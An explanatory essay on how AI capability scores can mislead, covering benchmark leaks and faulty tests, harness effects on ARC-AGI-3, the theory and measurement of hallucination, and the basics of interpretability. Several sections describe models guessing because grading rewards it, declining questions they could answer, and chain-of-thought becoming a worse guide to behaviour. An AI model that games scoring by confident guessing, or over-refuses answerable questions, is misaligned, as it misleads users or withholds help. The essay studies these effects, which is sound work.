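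According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. If a model's curve were as steep as Opus 4.5's, a 55% success rate on 16-hour tasks would give it a 50% horizon of about 23 hours, and a 65% success rate would give it one of 46 hours. With ten tasks of that length, one extra success would be enough to double the published figure. More long tasks would fix this, but they are expensive because timing three people on a 40-hour task takes three weeks of paid work, and some of them may fail.

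### Leaked and faulty questions

A higher score is evidence of better reasoning only if the model hadn't seen the answers in training. Questions get into training data when somebody posts them online, and a developer may include them without knowing it. Test designers try to prevent this by keeping questions private. ARC Prize, for example, publishes some ARC-AGI-3 games for practice but scores models on a "semi-private" set. It doesn't publish that set, but it has to send the games to the developers' servers during testing.

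Keeping test questions secret doesn't stop developers from training models on the same format. By the time GPT-6.2 reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3 in November, the public games had been available for eight months, and developers could have trained models on thousands of similar ones. That would teach real skills, such as testing each control before making a plan, but it would make the score a weaker guide to how a model handles kinds of problems it hasn't been prepared for.

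Flaws in a benchmark can make scores too low or too high. OpenAI found both kinds in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs for models to fix. In February 2026 it published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct fixes. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the set. A test might, for instance, require a function name that the problem description never mentions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which can raise their scores.

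The two faults together are worse than either alone. A capable programmer who had never seen the problems would fail many of the 82, and so might score no higher than about 84%. A model that remembered the original repair would know the required name and pass. A gain of a few points near the top of the scale could therefore come from better memory of the answers, and OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

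Epoch AI found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and released a corrected version in June 2026, with 43 problems in Tier 4 instead of 50. The Tier 4 scores of 5% in July 2025 and 97.6% in September 2026 are therefore not directly comparable, but the errors can't explain most of the difference. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems were so flawed that a model could never get credit for them, the two or three that the best model solved would have been about 9% of the remaining 29.

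Wrong official answers may still limit scores on Humanity's Last Exam. The research lab FutureHouse estimated in 2025 that published research contradicts the official answers to about 29% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. Even if the real share is half that, a model that knew the literature perfectly would lose points in those subjects for correct answers.

### How the harness changes the score

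GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026, which puzzled OpenAI's researchers because the company credited the same model with solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics. They looked at its games and traced much of its confusion to the official harness. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game afresh before each move. The harness kept Sol's past moves and brief notes about them, but dropped the oldest part of this history once it exceeded 175,000 characters.

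OpenAI changed two settings so that Sol kept its reasoning between moves and summarized old material instead of deleting it, which is called compaction. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about one sixth as much text. OpenAI ran these tests itself, but it is plausible that the settings caused the gain, because a player that loses its plan after each move would play badly.

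A low score can be as misleading as a high one. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined why two models scored 0.43% and 0.18% by comparing their written reasoning with a winning strategy for each game. This method can locate a mistake, but it can't easily show whether the model reasoned badly or had lost something it worked out ten moves earlier.

François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, largely accepted OpenAI's point. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but considered it fair to use general settings that are available to every customer. He conceded that comparisons are less equal when each company uses its own settings, but found this acceptable if everyone reports the settings and the cost.

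ARC Prize tested Astra both ways in September. With its Standard harness, a model keeps only the notes that it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning and compacts long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
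| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the adapter, Astra did better with reasoning switched off than it did at maximum effort without the adapter. The better score was also cheaper, about $19,000 for the 99.9% run against $26,000 for the 62.7% run. Effort mattered a great deal only when the model had to rely on its notes, perhaps because it then had to reconstruct so much at every move. (Why low effort did worse than none is unclear.)

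TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses. With ARC Prize's own harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%. With settings that preserve reasoning, Sol scored 38.3% and Astra 99.9%, but Sol's 38.3% comes from the public games. Those seem to be easier, since Sol scored 13.3% on them with ARC Prize's harness and 7.8% on the semi-private games. Either way, Astra is far better than Sol at these games.

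The 99.9% score is more relevant to a buyer who will use Astra in OpenAI's products, which preserve reasoning. But comparing models from several companies requires a common harness, even if it suits some models better than others.

A harness can also do part of the problem-solving. In a third set-up, ARC Prize let Astra write and run code, and for one maze game Astra built separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict patrol movements. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, since its human testers had neither code nor scratch paper. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that score for Claude Opus 5, which officially scored 30.16%. Strands makes the harness it used, so the claim needs independent confirmation. If it is confirmed, Opus 5 and Astra may differ more in how much help they need with these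 games than in their ability to solve them.

Scores from November are harder to compare with earlier ones because ARC Prize lists them without naming a harness next to them. It gives 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2. The same list gives GPT-6 Astra 99.95%, which matches its Provider Adapter run, so the November scores are probably comparable to the 99.9% score, not the 62.7% one.

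### Changed numbers and harder puzzles

Altering familiar problems also tests whether a model reasons or remembers. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 school math problems into templates and generated new versions with different names and numbers. Most models did somewhat worse on the new versions. Adding a clause that sounds relevant but isn't lowered accuracy more, by about 32 points for OpenAI's GPT-4o and about 17 for o1-preview, the company's first reasoning model. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. He has 190 kiwis, but several models subtracted the five small ones.

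The researchers concluded that the models matched patterns and didn't really reason. Desi Ivanova and colleagues replied in 2025 that the evidence from changing the numbers in the questions was weak. The score of a model with 95% accuracy will vary by about four points either way on different sets of 100 questions by chance, and the new versions tended to contain larger numbers, which make the arithmetic harder. Neither objection explains the errors on questions with irrelevant clauses. But a student who subtracted the small kiwis might have assumed that the teacher mentioned them for a reason, so some of those errors may reflect a wrong guess about what the questioner meant.

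A second Apple paper, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), caused a bigger argument. It tested reasoning models on puzzles, including the Towers of Hanoi, whose difficulty the researchers could raise step by step. Reasoning models beat ordinary ones at medium difficulty, but both failed completely once the puzzles became hard enough. Near that point the reasoning models began to write less, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the solution method hardly helped.

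In a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Alex Lawsen argued that the test had counted models' failures to do several impossible tasks as failures of reasoning. The 15-disk puzzle takes 32,767 moves, far more than the models' output limit allowed them to write out. Another puzzle, in which pairs of people cross a river in a boat that holds three, has no solution with six or more pairs. When Lawsen asked for a program that would print the moves for 15 disks, models wrote it correctly. He later described his reply as a joke that had gone viral and admitted that it contained errors, but he was right that the river puzzle is impossible with six or more pairs.

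His reply doesn't explain all the failures. The models had already begun to fail at around ten disks, which takes 1,023 moves and fits easily within the text limit. Compounding errors could account for that, but they can't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, and failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes 11. The models may have seen far more Tower of Hanoi puzzles than river crossings in training. The difference between the two results was probably the paper's best evidence, but the argument about text limits drew attention away from it.

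Results from newer models have overturned the broad claims. By late 2025, Meyerson and colleagues' system had solved the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks, though with a harness that split the task into single moves. When Queen and Zou retested published findings on 2026 models, five of nine claims about reasoning no longer held. ARC-AGI-3 changes much more than names and numbers, since each game has rules that the player has never seen. ARC Prize found that, with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human tester on 96% of levels. Astra kept notes on the objects, their positions and the effect of each control, in a shorthand that it made up as it played.

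Astra's result on the games is hard to explain as recall of memorized answers. Still, the games have fixed rules and definite goals. ARC Prize cautions that they lack the complexity of the real world and that Astra's result doesn't amount to human-level general intelligence.

### Problems nobody had solved

The best protection against leaked answers is a problem nobody has solved. In its Astra announcement, OpenAI published two results about prime numbers. Mathematicians had known for more than a decade that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently lowered that limit to 240, and Astra helped lower it to 186. Astra also improved part of a bound on unusually large gaps between primes that had stood for more than 80 years. Proofs also reduce the risk of crediting a model for a lucky answer, because mathematicians can check every step.

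Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes during testing. It also reports that the model took 30 hours to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. That proof has existed since the 1990s, so the second task instead tests whether the model can fill in a very large number of small steps without a mistake. The checking program would have rejected any step that didn't follow.

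Results on newly written problems are broadly consistent with these claims. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second on the hard part of CritPt v2, a test of physics reasoning. The same two models lead its overall index. They would probably not do so well on specialist physics if their high scores elsewhere came mainly from leaked questions.

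Open problems are much better at showing that a model can reason than at showing how often it does. OpenAI and Anthropic chose which results to announce, and neither company's announcement says how many other problems its model failed to solve. "Helped" could also mean anything from finding the main idea to tidying up a calculation. A model that solves one open problem in a hundred can produce an impressive list of discoveries if a company gives it enough problems and pays experts to find the good proofs, but a mathematician who gives it a single problem would usually get a wrong answer or none.

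## Why models guess and whether better reasoning stops it

Better reasoning prevents some false statements, such as errors in arithmetic, but it can't supply a fact that a model never learned. When a fact is missing, a model either answers "I don't know" or guesses, and training largely determines which it does. A new model can solve harder problems than its predecessor and still guess more often, as happened in 2025 with OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini.

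In the best-known explanation of guessing, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that pre-training leads to false statements even if the training text contains none. They also argue that post-training doesn't get rid of guessing because the usual way of grading models rewards it. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI. A peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, appeared in *Nature* in May 2026.

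### Producing true statements and recognizing them

The argument starts from the claim that producing only valid statements is at least as hard as recognizing them. Imagine a quiz in which half the items are true statements from the training text and half are plausible errors picked at random. Any language model can take this quiz, because it assigns a probability to every statement. It accepts a statement if the probability is above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors, and otherwise rejects it. Kalai and colleagues prove that

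share of false output ≥ 2 × (share of quiz items misjudged) − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration as the difference between the share of the training text above the cut-off and the share of the model's output above it.

The proof covers the two kinds of mistake a model can make on the quiz. If the model accepts an error, it gave that error a probability of more than 1/E, so it will sometimes produce it. If the model rejects, say, 10% of the true statements, then 10% of the training text lies below the cut-off, and so does 10% of the model's own output if it is calibrated. Nearly all of that output must be false, because the valid statements below the cut-off have a combined probability of at most V/E. The factor of 2 is there because each kind of mistake can occur on only half the quiz.

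A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know". V/E, the ratio of valid replies to wrong ones, is therefore 2/364, or about 0.5%. A perfectly calibrated model that gets 10% of the quiz wrong must give a false answer at least 19% of the time.

Hallucination isn't inevitable, as Kalai and colleagues agree, because a program that always replies "I don't know" never makes a false statement. Their result applies to base models, which have had only pre-training, and they show that pre-training pushes δ towards zero. Pre-training would never produce a program that always declines, because such a program would predict the training text very badly.

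Because people rarely use base models, this reply also means that the theorem can explain how false statements arise but not why they remain in finished products. After pre-training, GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy, but the match was weaker after reinforcement learning.

### Facts that follow no pattern

Some statements are much harder to recognize as true than others. A model can learn to avoid almost all misspellings because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the research, compares this to sorting photos of pets. An algorithm can learn to tell cats from dogs, but it can't learn to identify a pet's birthday, however many photos it is trained on.

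For facts like these, Kalai and colleagues estimate the error rate from the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. The method comes from Alan Turing. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about a fifth. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear once, about 20% of similar questions will be about people whose birthdays the model has never seen. A calibrated base model will still give dates for most of them, because the training text usually gives a date, and nearly all those dates will be wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved an earlier version of this result that didn't allow for questions or for "I don't know" as a reply.

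The guaranteed minimum error rate falls further below 20% when there is less training data, because one of the terms to subtract is (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. This term is about 12 percentage points for a million examples and 1.5 points for a hundred million. If 20% of facts are seen once, the guaranteed minimum is therefore only about 8% with a million examples, compared with 18% with a hundred million.

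Most facts are probably not completely arbitrary. A person's name hints at a nationality, and a university is more likely to date from 1900 than from 1500. But even if a hint narrows a date to a few dozen years, most guesses will be wrong. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 201 models on about 1,300 factual questions that ranged from famous to very obscure. Models gave wrong answers to fewer than 1% of the questions about capitals but to 37–47% of those about years, such as when an institution was founded, for which any plausible four-digit number can pass as an answer.

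Search can supply a missing fact, but Kalai and colleagues argue that a model that has learned to guess will still guess when a search fails.

### Grading that rewards a guess

Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing can therefore raise a model's score but not lower it, since even a randomly guessed birthday is occasionally right. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives some, but it may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains an invented detail.

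OpenAI illustrates the effect with two of its own models on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

Ranked by accuracy, o4-mini wins. But if each wrong answer costs more than about 0.04 points, gpt-5-thinking-mini has the higher score.

Kalai and colleagues propose that every test question should state a confidence threshold, t. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, a right one earns 1, and "I don't know" earns 0. A model whose answer has probability p of being right can then expect to score

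p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75 the penalty is 3, so a guess that is 60% likely to be right scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, and the model should abstain. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty for this threshold as 2, which is a slip.)

| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Average score, 60% sure | Average score, 80% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
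| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea that some school examinations use. The new proposals are to state the threshold in the question and to change the main tests, such as those for coding, instead of adding more hallucination tests. When the threshold is secret, a model that answers often can score best under one penalty and a model that answers less often can score best under another. Stating the threshold lets one model score best under all of them, by answering more questions when t is low and fewer when it is high. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioral calibration, and a tester can check for it by running the same questions at several thresholds.

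The claim that grading causes guessing is the least proven part of the argument. Benchmarks measure finished models, and OpenAI concedes in its summary that they don't directly cause hallucinations. The proposed link is that developers shape their models to do well on them. Vempala, in a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, described the work as "entirely theoretical". *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) provides some experimental support. It gave "I don't know" some credit during reinforcement learning, and moderate credit significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. So rewards during training do affect guessing, but it is less clear how much public leaderboards influence those rewards.

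The 2025 paper also claims that only changing how the main tests are scored can solve the problem. That seems too strong, because OpenAI cut wrong answers on SimpleQA from 75% to 26% between two small models while most major tests still gave no credit for abstaining. But accuracy fell by two points, which a developer may or may not be willing to accept.

Penalties for wrong answers can also reward models for declining to answer. At t = 0.75, o4-mini's answers in the table would score −201 per hundred questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini's −56, while a model that declined every question would score 0. Neither model had been told about such a penalty, and a well-calibrated model would answer fewer questions if it had. In tests so far, this problem has been mostly theoretical. Jackson and colleagues ran 36 models on AA-Omniscience, which subtracts a point for each error. The most cautious model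 attempted 42% of the questions, and the next most cautious attempted 65%.

The risk is more serious in training. If a model abstains in every sampled attempt at a question, the usual group-based reinforcement learning method has no signal to push it back towards answering, just as it has none when every attempt is wrong. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) is about this kind of collapse and how to repair it.

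Threshold scoring works only if a model has a usable measure of its own confidence. OpenAI argues that estimating confidence takes much less computation than answering correctly. For example, a small model with no knowledge of Māori can decline a question in Māori, but a model with a little has to estimate whether that is enough to answer, which is harder.

### How a familiar name can lead to a guess

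Research on models' internals suggests why partial knowledge leads models to guess. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how features influence one another inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. They found that when a user asked a question, one group of features was active by default and made the model decline to answer. Other features responded to familiar names and suppressed that group.

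The researchers asked which sport Michael Jordan plays. His name activated the familiarity features, which turned off the tendency to decline, and the model answered "basketball". When they asked about Michael Batkin, a made-up name, the tendency to decline stayed on and the model answered that it didn't know. They then asked about Batkin again while artificially activating the familiarity features, and the model answered that he played chess. This is much better evidence than a correlation because changing the features changed the answer.

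The mechanism fails when a name is familiar but the requested fact is missing. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a famous paper he didn't write. His name was familiar enough to suppress its default of declining to answer, although the model apparently had no reliable memory of his papers.

Li's results suggest that this mismatch is common for well-known subjects. For obscure institutions and places, models got 30% of the names and 26% of the founding years right. For prominent ones, they got 73% of the names right but only 47% of the years. Each mention of a famous bridge reinforces its name, but few mentions say when it opened.

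Fan and colleagues, who built HalluHard, found a similar pattern without looking inside models. They asked models about obscure but real artworks and research papers, and about invented ones in the same wording. Models declined more often when the item was invented and made things up more often when it was real. The researchers suggest that an obscure item leaves a few traces in the training data, enough to prompt a guess but too few for a correct answer. This fits Anthropic's account well but doesn't prove that other models use the same features. Anthropic demonstrated the mechanism in one model with a small number of examples.

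### The reasoning models that guessed more

OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, from April 2025, has the clearest example of reasoning and factual reliability moving in opposite directions. PersonQA is an OpenAI test of facts about people. Both new models were better at math and coding than o1, the company's earlier reasoning model, but both had higher hallucination rates on PersonQA:

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Remainder |
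|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |

The last column assumes that both rates are shares of all questions, in which case the remainder is mostly abstentions. Under that assumption, o3 answered 29 more questions per hundred than o1, 12 more correctly and 17 more incorrectly. On balance, about 41% of these extra answers were correct. Under threshold scoring, they would raise o3's score only if t were below 0.41.

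OpenAI gave a similar explanation for o3, which it said makes more claims overall and therefore more accurate and more inaccurate ones. But o4-mini got fewer questions right than o1 as well as more wrong. OpenAI attributed this to the model's smaller size, because smaller models have less factual knowledge.

The system card didn't establish why o3 abstained so much less. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers is a plausible cause. If a right answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, training rewards guessing in the way Kalai and colleagues describe for benchmarks. Fan and colleagues cite a warning from Song and colleagues (2025) that this kind of training can make models less likely to decline unanswerable questions.

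But a reasoning model doesn't have to guess more. The reasoning model gpt-5-thinking-mini, released four months after o3 and o4-mini, is much more cautious. Its accuracy was nearly the same as that of its predecessor, o4-mini, so the difference was mostly that it abstained more readily.

### Does more reasoning effort help?

With o1 and o3, both the model and its training changed. Reasoning effort is easier to isolate because a tester can change it without changing the weights. Fan and colleagues did this on the legal questions in HalluHard, using models without web search. The hallucination rate for these questions is the share of cited claims that fail a check against their source.

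| Reasoning effort | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | not tested |
| Low | 28.8% | 46.2% |
| Medium | 33.5% | 44.7% |
| High | 25.7% | 44.8% |

For GPT-5.2, a little reasoning made a large difference, but more had no consistent effect. The 4.7-point rise from low to medium effort may be chance. The 95% margin on the difference would be about 3.4 points if the roughly 1,450 claims at each setting were independent. But the claims came from only 100 conversations, and claims in the same conversation tend to be right or wrong together, so the true margin is larger.

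For Opus 4.5, extra effort slightly lowered the share of claims that were false but raised the total number of false claims. The answers were more detailed at high effort, so Fan and colleagues had 1,454 claims to check, compared with 1,184 at low effort. At the measured rates, about 650 claims failed at high effort and 550 at low effort.

Reasoning helped other models less than it helped GPT-5.2. DeepSeek's reasoning model averaged 76.8% across all four HalluHard subjects, and its ordinary counterpart averaged 75.8%. In the test with obscure and invented items, GPT-5.2 abstained much more often with reasoning on, while DeepSeek's models abstained less often. Companies use the word "reasoning" for different training methods, and only some of these seem to teach a model to detect when it lacks a fact.

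In the subjects that required citations, hallucination rates rose with each turn of a conversation, and 3% to 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer reappeared in later ones. In programming, rates fell with each turn, probably because the questions became narrower.

### Separating knowledge, reasoning, abstention and search

An upgrade can reduce false statements in several ways, and evidence that one works is little evidence that the others do. Reasoning most clearly helps with errors that don't come from a missing fact. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", the ordinary model DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. The company's reasoning model, R1, spelled out the word letter by letter and correctly counted one.

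Reasoning adds much less when the fact is rare. Li compared 30 models with and without their thinking mode. Accuracy rose by 2.3 points on average with thinking on, but individual models ranged from an 11-point fall to a 17-point rise. The gain was largest on moderately obscure questions and disappeared on the most obscure. Li interprets this to mean that reasoning helps a model retrieve stored knowledge but can't create new knowledge. That seems right, but some of the falls came from models that declined to answer more often when they reasoned, so the average reflects changes in caution as well as retrieval.

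A model's factual knowledge depends mainly on its size. Among the 93 models with published sizes that Li used for the estimate, each tenfold increase in the number of weights added about 16 points of accuracy. Newer models were hardly more accurate than older ones of the same size, with an estimated gain of 0.13 points a month that could easily be zero. Scores on GPQA Diamond, the difficult science test, rose by about 2 points a month at a fixed size. If Li is right, developers have found ways to make models reason much better without making them larger, but not ways to add many more facts.

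Declining to answer can reduce a model's errors without adding knowledge, as it did for gpt-5-thinking-mini, but it can also hide knowledge the model has. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% on Li's questions, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. On one of the more obscure sets, the newer model declined 85% of the questions and the older one 15%. Sonnet 4 may well have been able to answer many of the questions it declined, though Li's test can't confirm that.

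Search had a larger effect than reasoning on HalluHard. Averaged over the four subjects, reasoning lowered GPT-5.2's hallucination rate from 58.8% to 53.8%, and adding web search lowered it to 38.2%. Search lowered Opus 4.5's average from 60.0% to 30.2%. Search cut Opus 4.5's rate on medical guidelines from 85.6% to 29.2%, but Opus 4.5's rate on programming rose slightly, from 25.7% to 29.0%, as did GPT-5.2's on legal cases.

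These separate effects help explain why general ability is a poor guide to factual reliability. In November 2025, Jackson and colleagues compared models' net scores on AA-Omniscience with their scores on a general intelligence index, and found that models with high intelligence scores didn't reliably have high net scores. GPT-5 at high effort tied for the best accuracy, 39%, but gave a wrong answer to 81% of the questions it didn't get right, for a net score of about −10. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, got only 16% right but gave a wrong answer to 26% of the questions it didn't get right, for a net score of about −6. Llama 3.1 405B, an older model with modest general scores, also had a higher net score than many more capable models.

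HalluHard seems to show the opposite. Larger and newer models within a family nearly always did better on it, with average hallucination rates of 85.1% for GPT-5-nano, 75.9% for GPT-5-mini, 71.8% for GPT-5 and 58.8% for GPT-5.2. The two tests' results probably differ because HalluHard asks for detailed answers with citations, a format in which models rarely abstain, so a model that knows more has a clear advantage. AA-Omniscience invites models to decline, so its net score also depends on how each company has trained its models to handle uncertainty, which has little to do with how well they reason.

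### Whether newer models guess less

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (2024), Zhou and colleagues compared successive models from three families, including OpenAI's models up to GPT-4. They asked questions of varying difficulty in areas such as addition, anagrams, geography and science, and sorted the replies into correct, incorrect and avoidant. Larger models with more training to follow instructions got more answers right, but they also avoided far fewer questions, so they gave plausible wrong answers to many that earlier models would have avoided. People who checked the answers often accepted the wrong ones.

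Li's 2026 measurements show that how often models guess can change within months. For questions on obscure facts, Li calculated wrong answers as a share of wrong answers and refusals combined. This share was 98–99% for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which OpenAI released in April 2025, as Zhou and colleagues' trend would predict. It was 3–4% for the small GPT-5 models, nano and mini, released that August. Size doesn't have a consistent effect either. The share was 89–97% for Google's smaller Gemma models and as low as 10% for its much larger Gemini 3.1 Pro.

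The 3–4% figure for GPT-5 covers only small models and depends heavily on the questions, so it doesn't show that OpenAI had solved the problem. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini gave a wrong answer to a third of the questions it didn't get right (26 out of 78). For the full-size GPT-5, that rate was 81% on AA-Omniscience, although that test also encourages abstaining. Many of Li's hardest questions ask about little-known researchers and explicitly invite the model to say if it doesn't know the person, which makes it easier to decline.

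Li's study is also a single-author preprint, and Li reports that an AI coding agent ran the experiments and wrote the paper. Outside readers found that an earlier version didn't score answers as described, and Li changed the scoring in response. That problem is less likely to affect the guessing figures, because they only count wrong answers and refusals and don't depend on any penalty.

Even an accurate figure of 3–4% wouldn't show whether a model abstains on the right questions. The model might decline only when it lacks a fact, or it might decline nearly every obscure question, including ones it could answer correctly. Threshold scoring could distinguish these cases. If a tester lowers the confidence threshold t from 0.9 to 0, a model that abstains based on its confidence should start answering many of the questions it had declined and get a fair number of them right, while a model that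 is merely cautious would go on declining.

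## What interpretability is and how it can be scored

Interpretability is how well people can explain or predict what a model does by applying a stated method to its internals or its written reasoning. A model's answers can show whether it declines the right questions, but finding out why it declines them requires examining its internals or reasoning. Interpretability depends on the method and the observer as well as the model.

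The same image-recognition network can get different interpretability scores depending on how it is tested. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, showed people nine images that strongly activated one unit of a network and nine that barely did, then asked which of two new photographs activated the unit more. The interpretability score was the share of correct answers, so guessing would give 0.5. People scored about 0.8 when the examples were real photographs. For every network in the study, they scored lower when the examples were synthetic images that an algorithm had generated to activate the unit. Scores also dropped sharply when the two new photographs were less extreme in how much they activated the unit.

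### Three things an upgrade might improve

A developer who calls a new model more interpretable could mean that its internals are more orderly, with each part doing one recognizable job. The developer could also mean that the tools for studying internals have improved, or that the model's chain of thought is easier to read and a better guide to its behavior. Researchers test these chain-of-thought properties separately, under the names faithfulness and monitorability. New training can change the internals and the chain of thought, but not the tools.

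In this invented example, auditors search an old and a new version of a model for planted flaws, first with an old tool and then with a new one. Other people try to predict each version's behavior from its chain of thought. The figures are success rates.

| Method | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Internals, old tool | 40% | 36% |
| Internals, new tool | 55% | 50% |
| Reading the chain of thought | 80% | 65% |

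A developer who tested each version with the tool available at the time would report a rise from 40% to 50%. The whole rise comes from the better tool, since the new version is harder to interpret with either one. The new version's written reasoning has also become a worse guide.

### Activations, features and superposition

As a model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a list of numbers, called activations. Activations change with every input, unlike the model's weights, which stay fixed after training. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model that researchers often study, the list has 2,304 numbers. They often call each position in the list a neuron.

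One way to interpret a model is to look at which inputs activate each neuron. This sometimes works for image networks, where researchers have found neurons that respond to cars or wheels, but it mostly fails for language models. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that he and his colleagues found some neurons with a clear meaning, but that the vast majority responded to a jumble of unrelated words and concepts.

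The usual explanation is superposition. A model has to represent far more concepts than it has neurons, so it represents each concept as a pattern across many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many patterns. These patterns are the features. Two neurons, for example, can represent three concepts:

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 1 | 0 |
| Law | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Music | −0.5 | −0.87 |

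If neuron 1 is at −0.5, the text could be about law or music, but the two neurons together show which. We can measure how well the activations match a concept's pattern by multiplying the two lists position by position and adding the results, which gives 1 for a perfect match. A text about a dog in a court case would activate both the dog and law patterns, and the activations would add up to 0.5 and 0.87. The match would then be only about 0.5 for each concept. Concepts that share neurons therefore interfere with one another, but this does little harm if only a few are active at a time, and most sentences are about very few of the things a model can represent.

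### Sparse autoencoders

To separate the features, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, on the model's activations. It describes each list of activations as a combination of a few features from a long list, then approximately rebuilds the original numbers from that description. For Gemma 2 2B, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used a list of 73,728 features, with 80 to 320 typically active at once.

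In the standard version, training minimizes

reconstruction error + λ × total strength of the active features

The reconstruction error is the sum of the squared differences between the original activations and the rebuilt ones. Training minimizes a loss equal to this error plus λ times the total strength of the features used, so a larger λ penalizes long descriptions more heavily. Suppose the activations are 3 and 4. One description uses two features with strengths 2 and 1.5 and rebuilds the activations as 2.8 and 4.1, an error of 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05. Another uses five features with a total strength of 6 and rebuilds the activations exactly. When λ is 0.1, the loss is 0.05 + 0.35 = 0.40 for the short description and 0.60 for the long one, so training favors the short one. When λ is 0.01, the losses are 0.085 and 0.06, so training favors the long one. The features that researchers find in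 a model therefore depend partly on the λ they choose.

A person or a language model has to name each feature the autoencoder finds, by looking at the texts that activate it most. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in its mid-sized model Claude 3 Sonnet. In the same essay, he guesses that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, in which case Anthropic had found about 3% of them at most.

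### Changing a signal and watching the output

A feature that is active whenever a text mentions a bridge may have no effect on what the model writes. Researchers test for an effect by changing the feature and checking whether the output changes. When Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. The company's experiment with the made-up name Michael Batkin used the same method.

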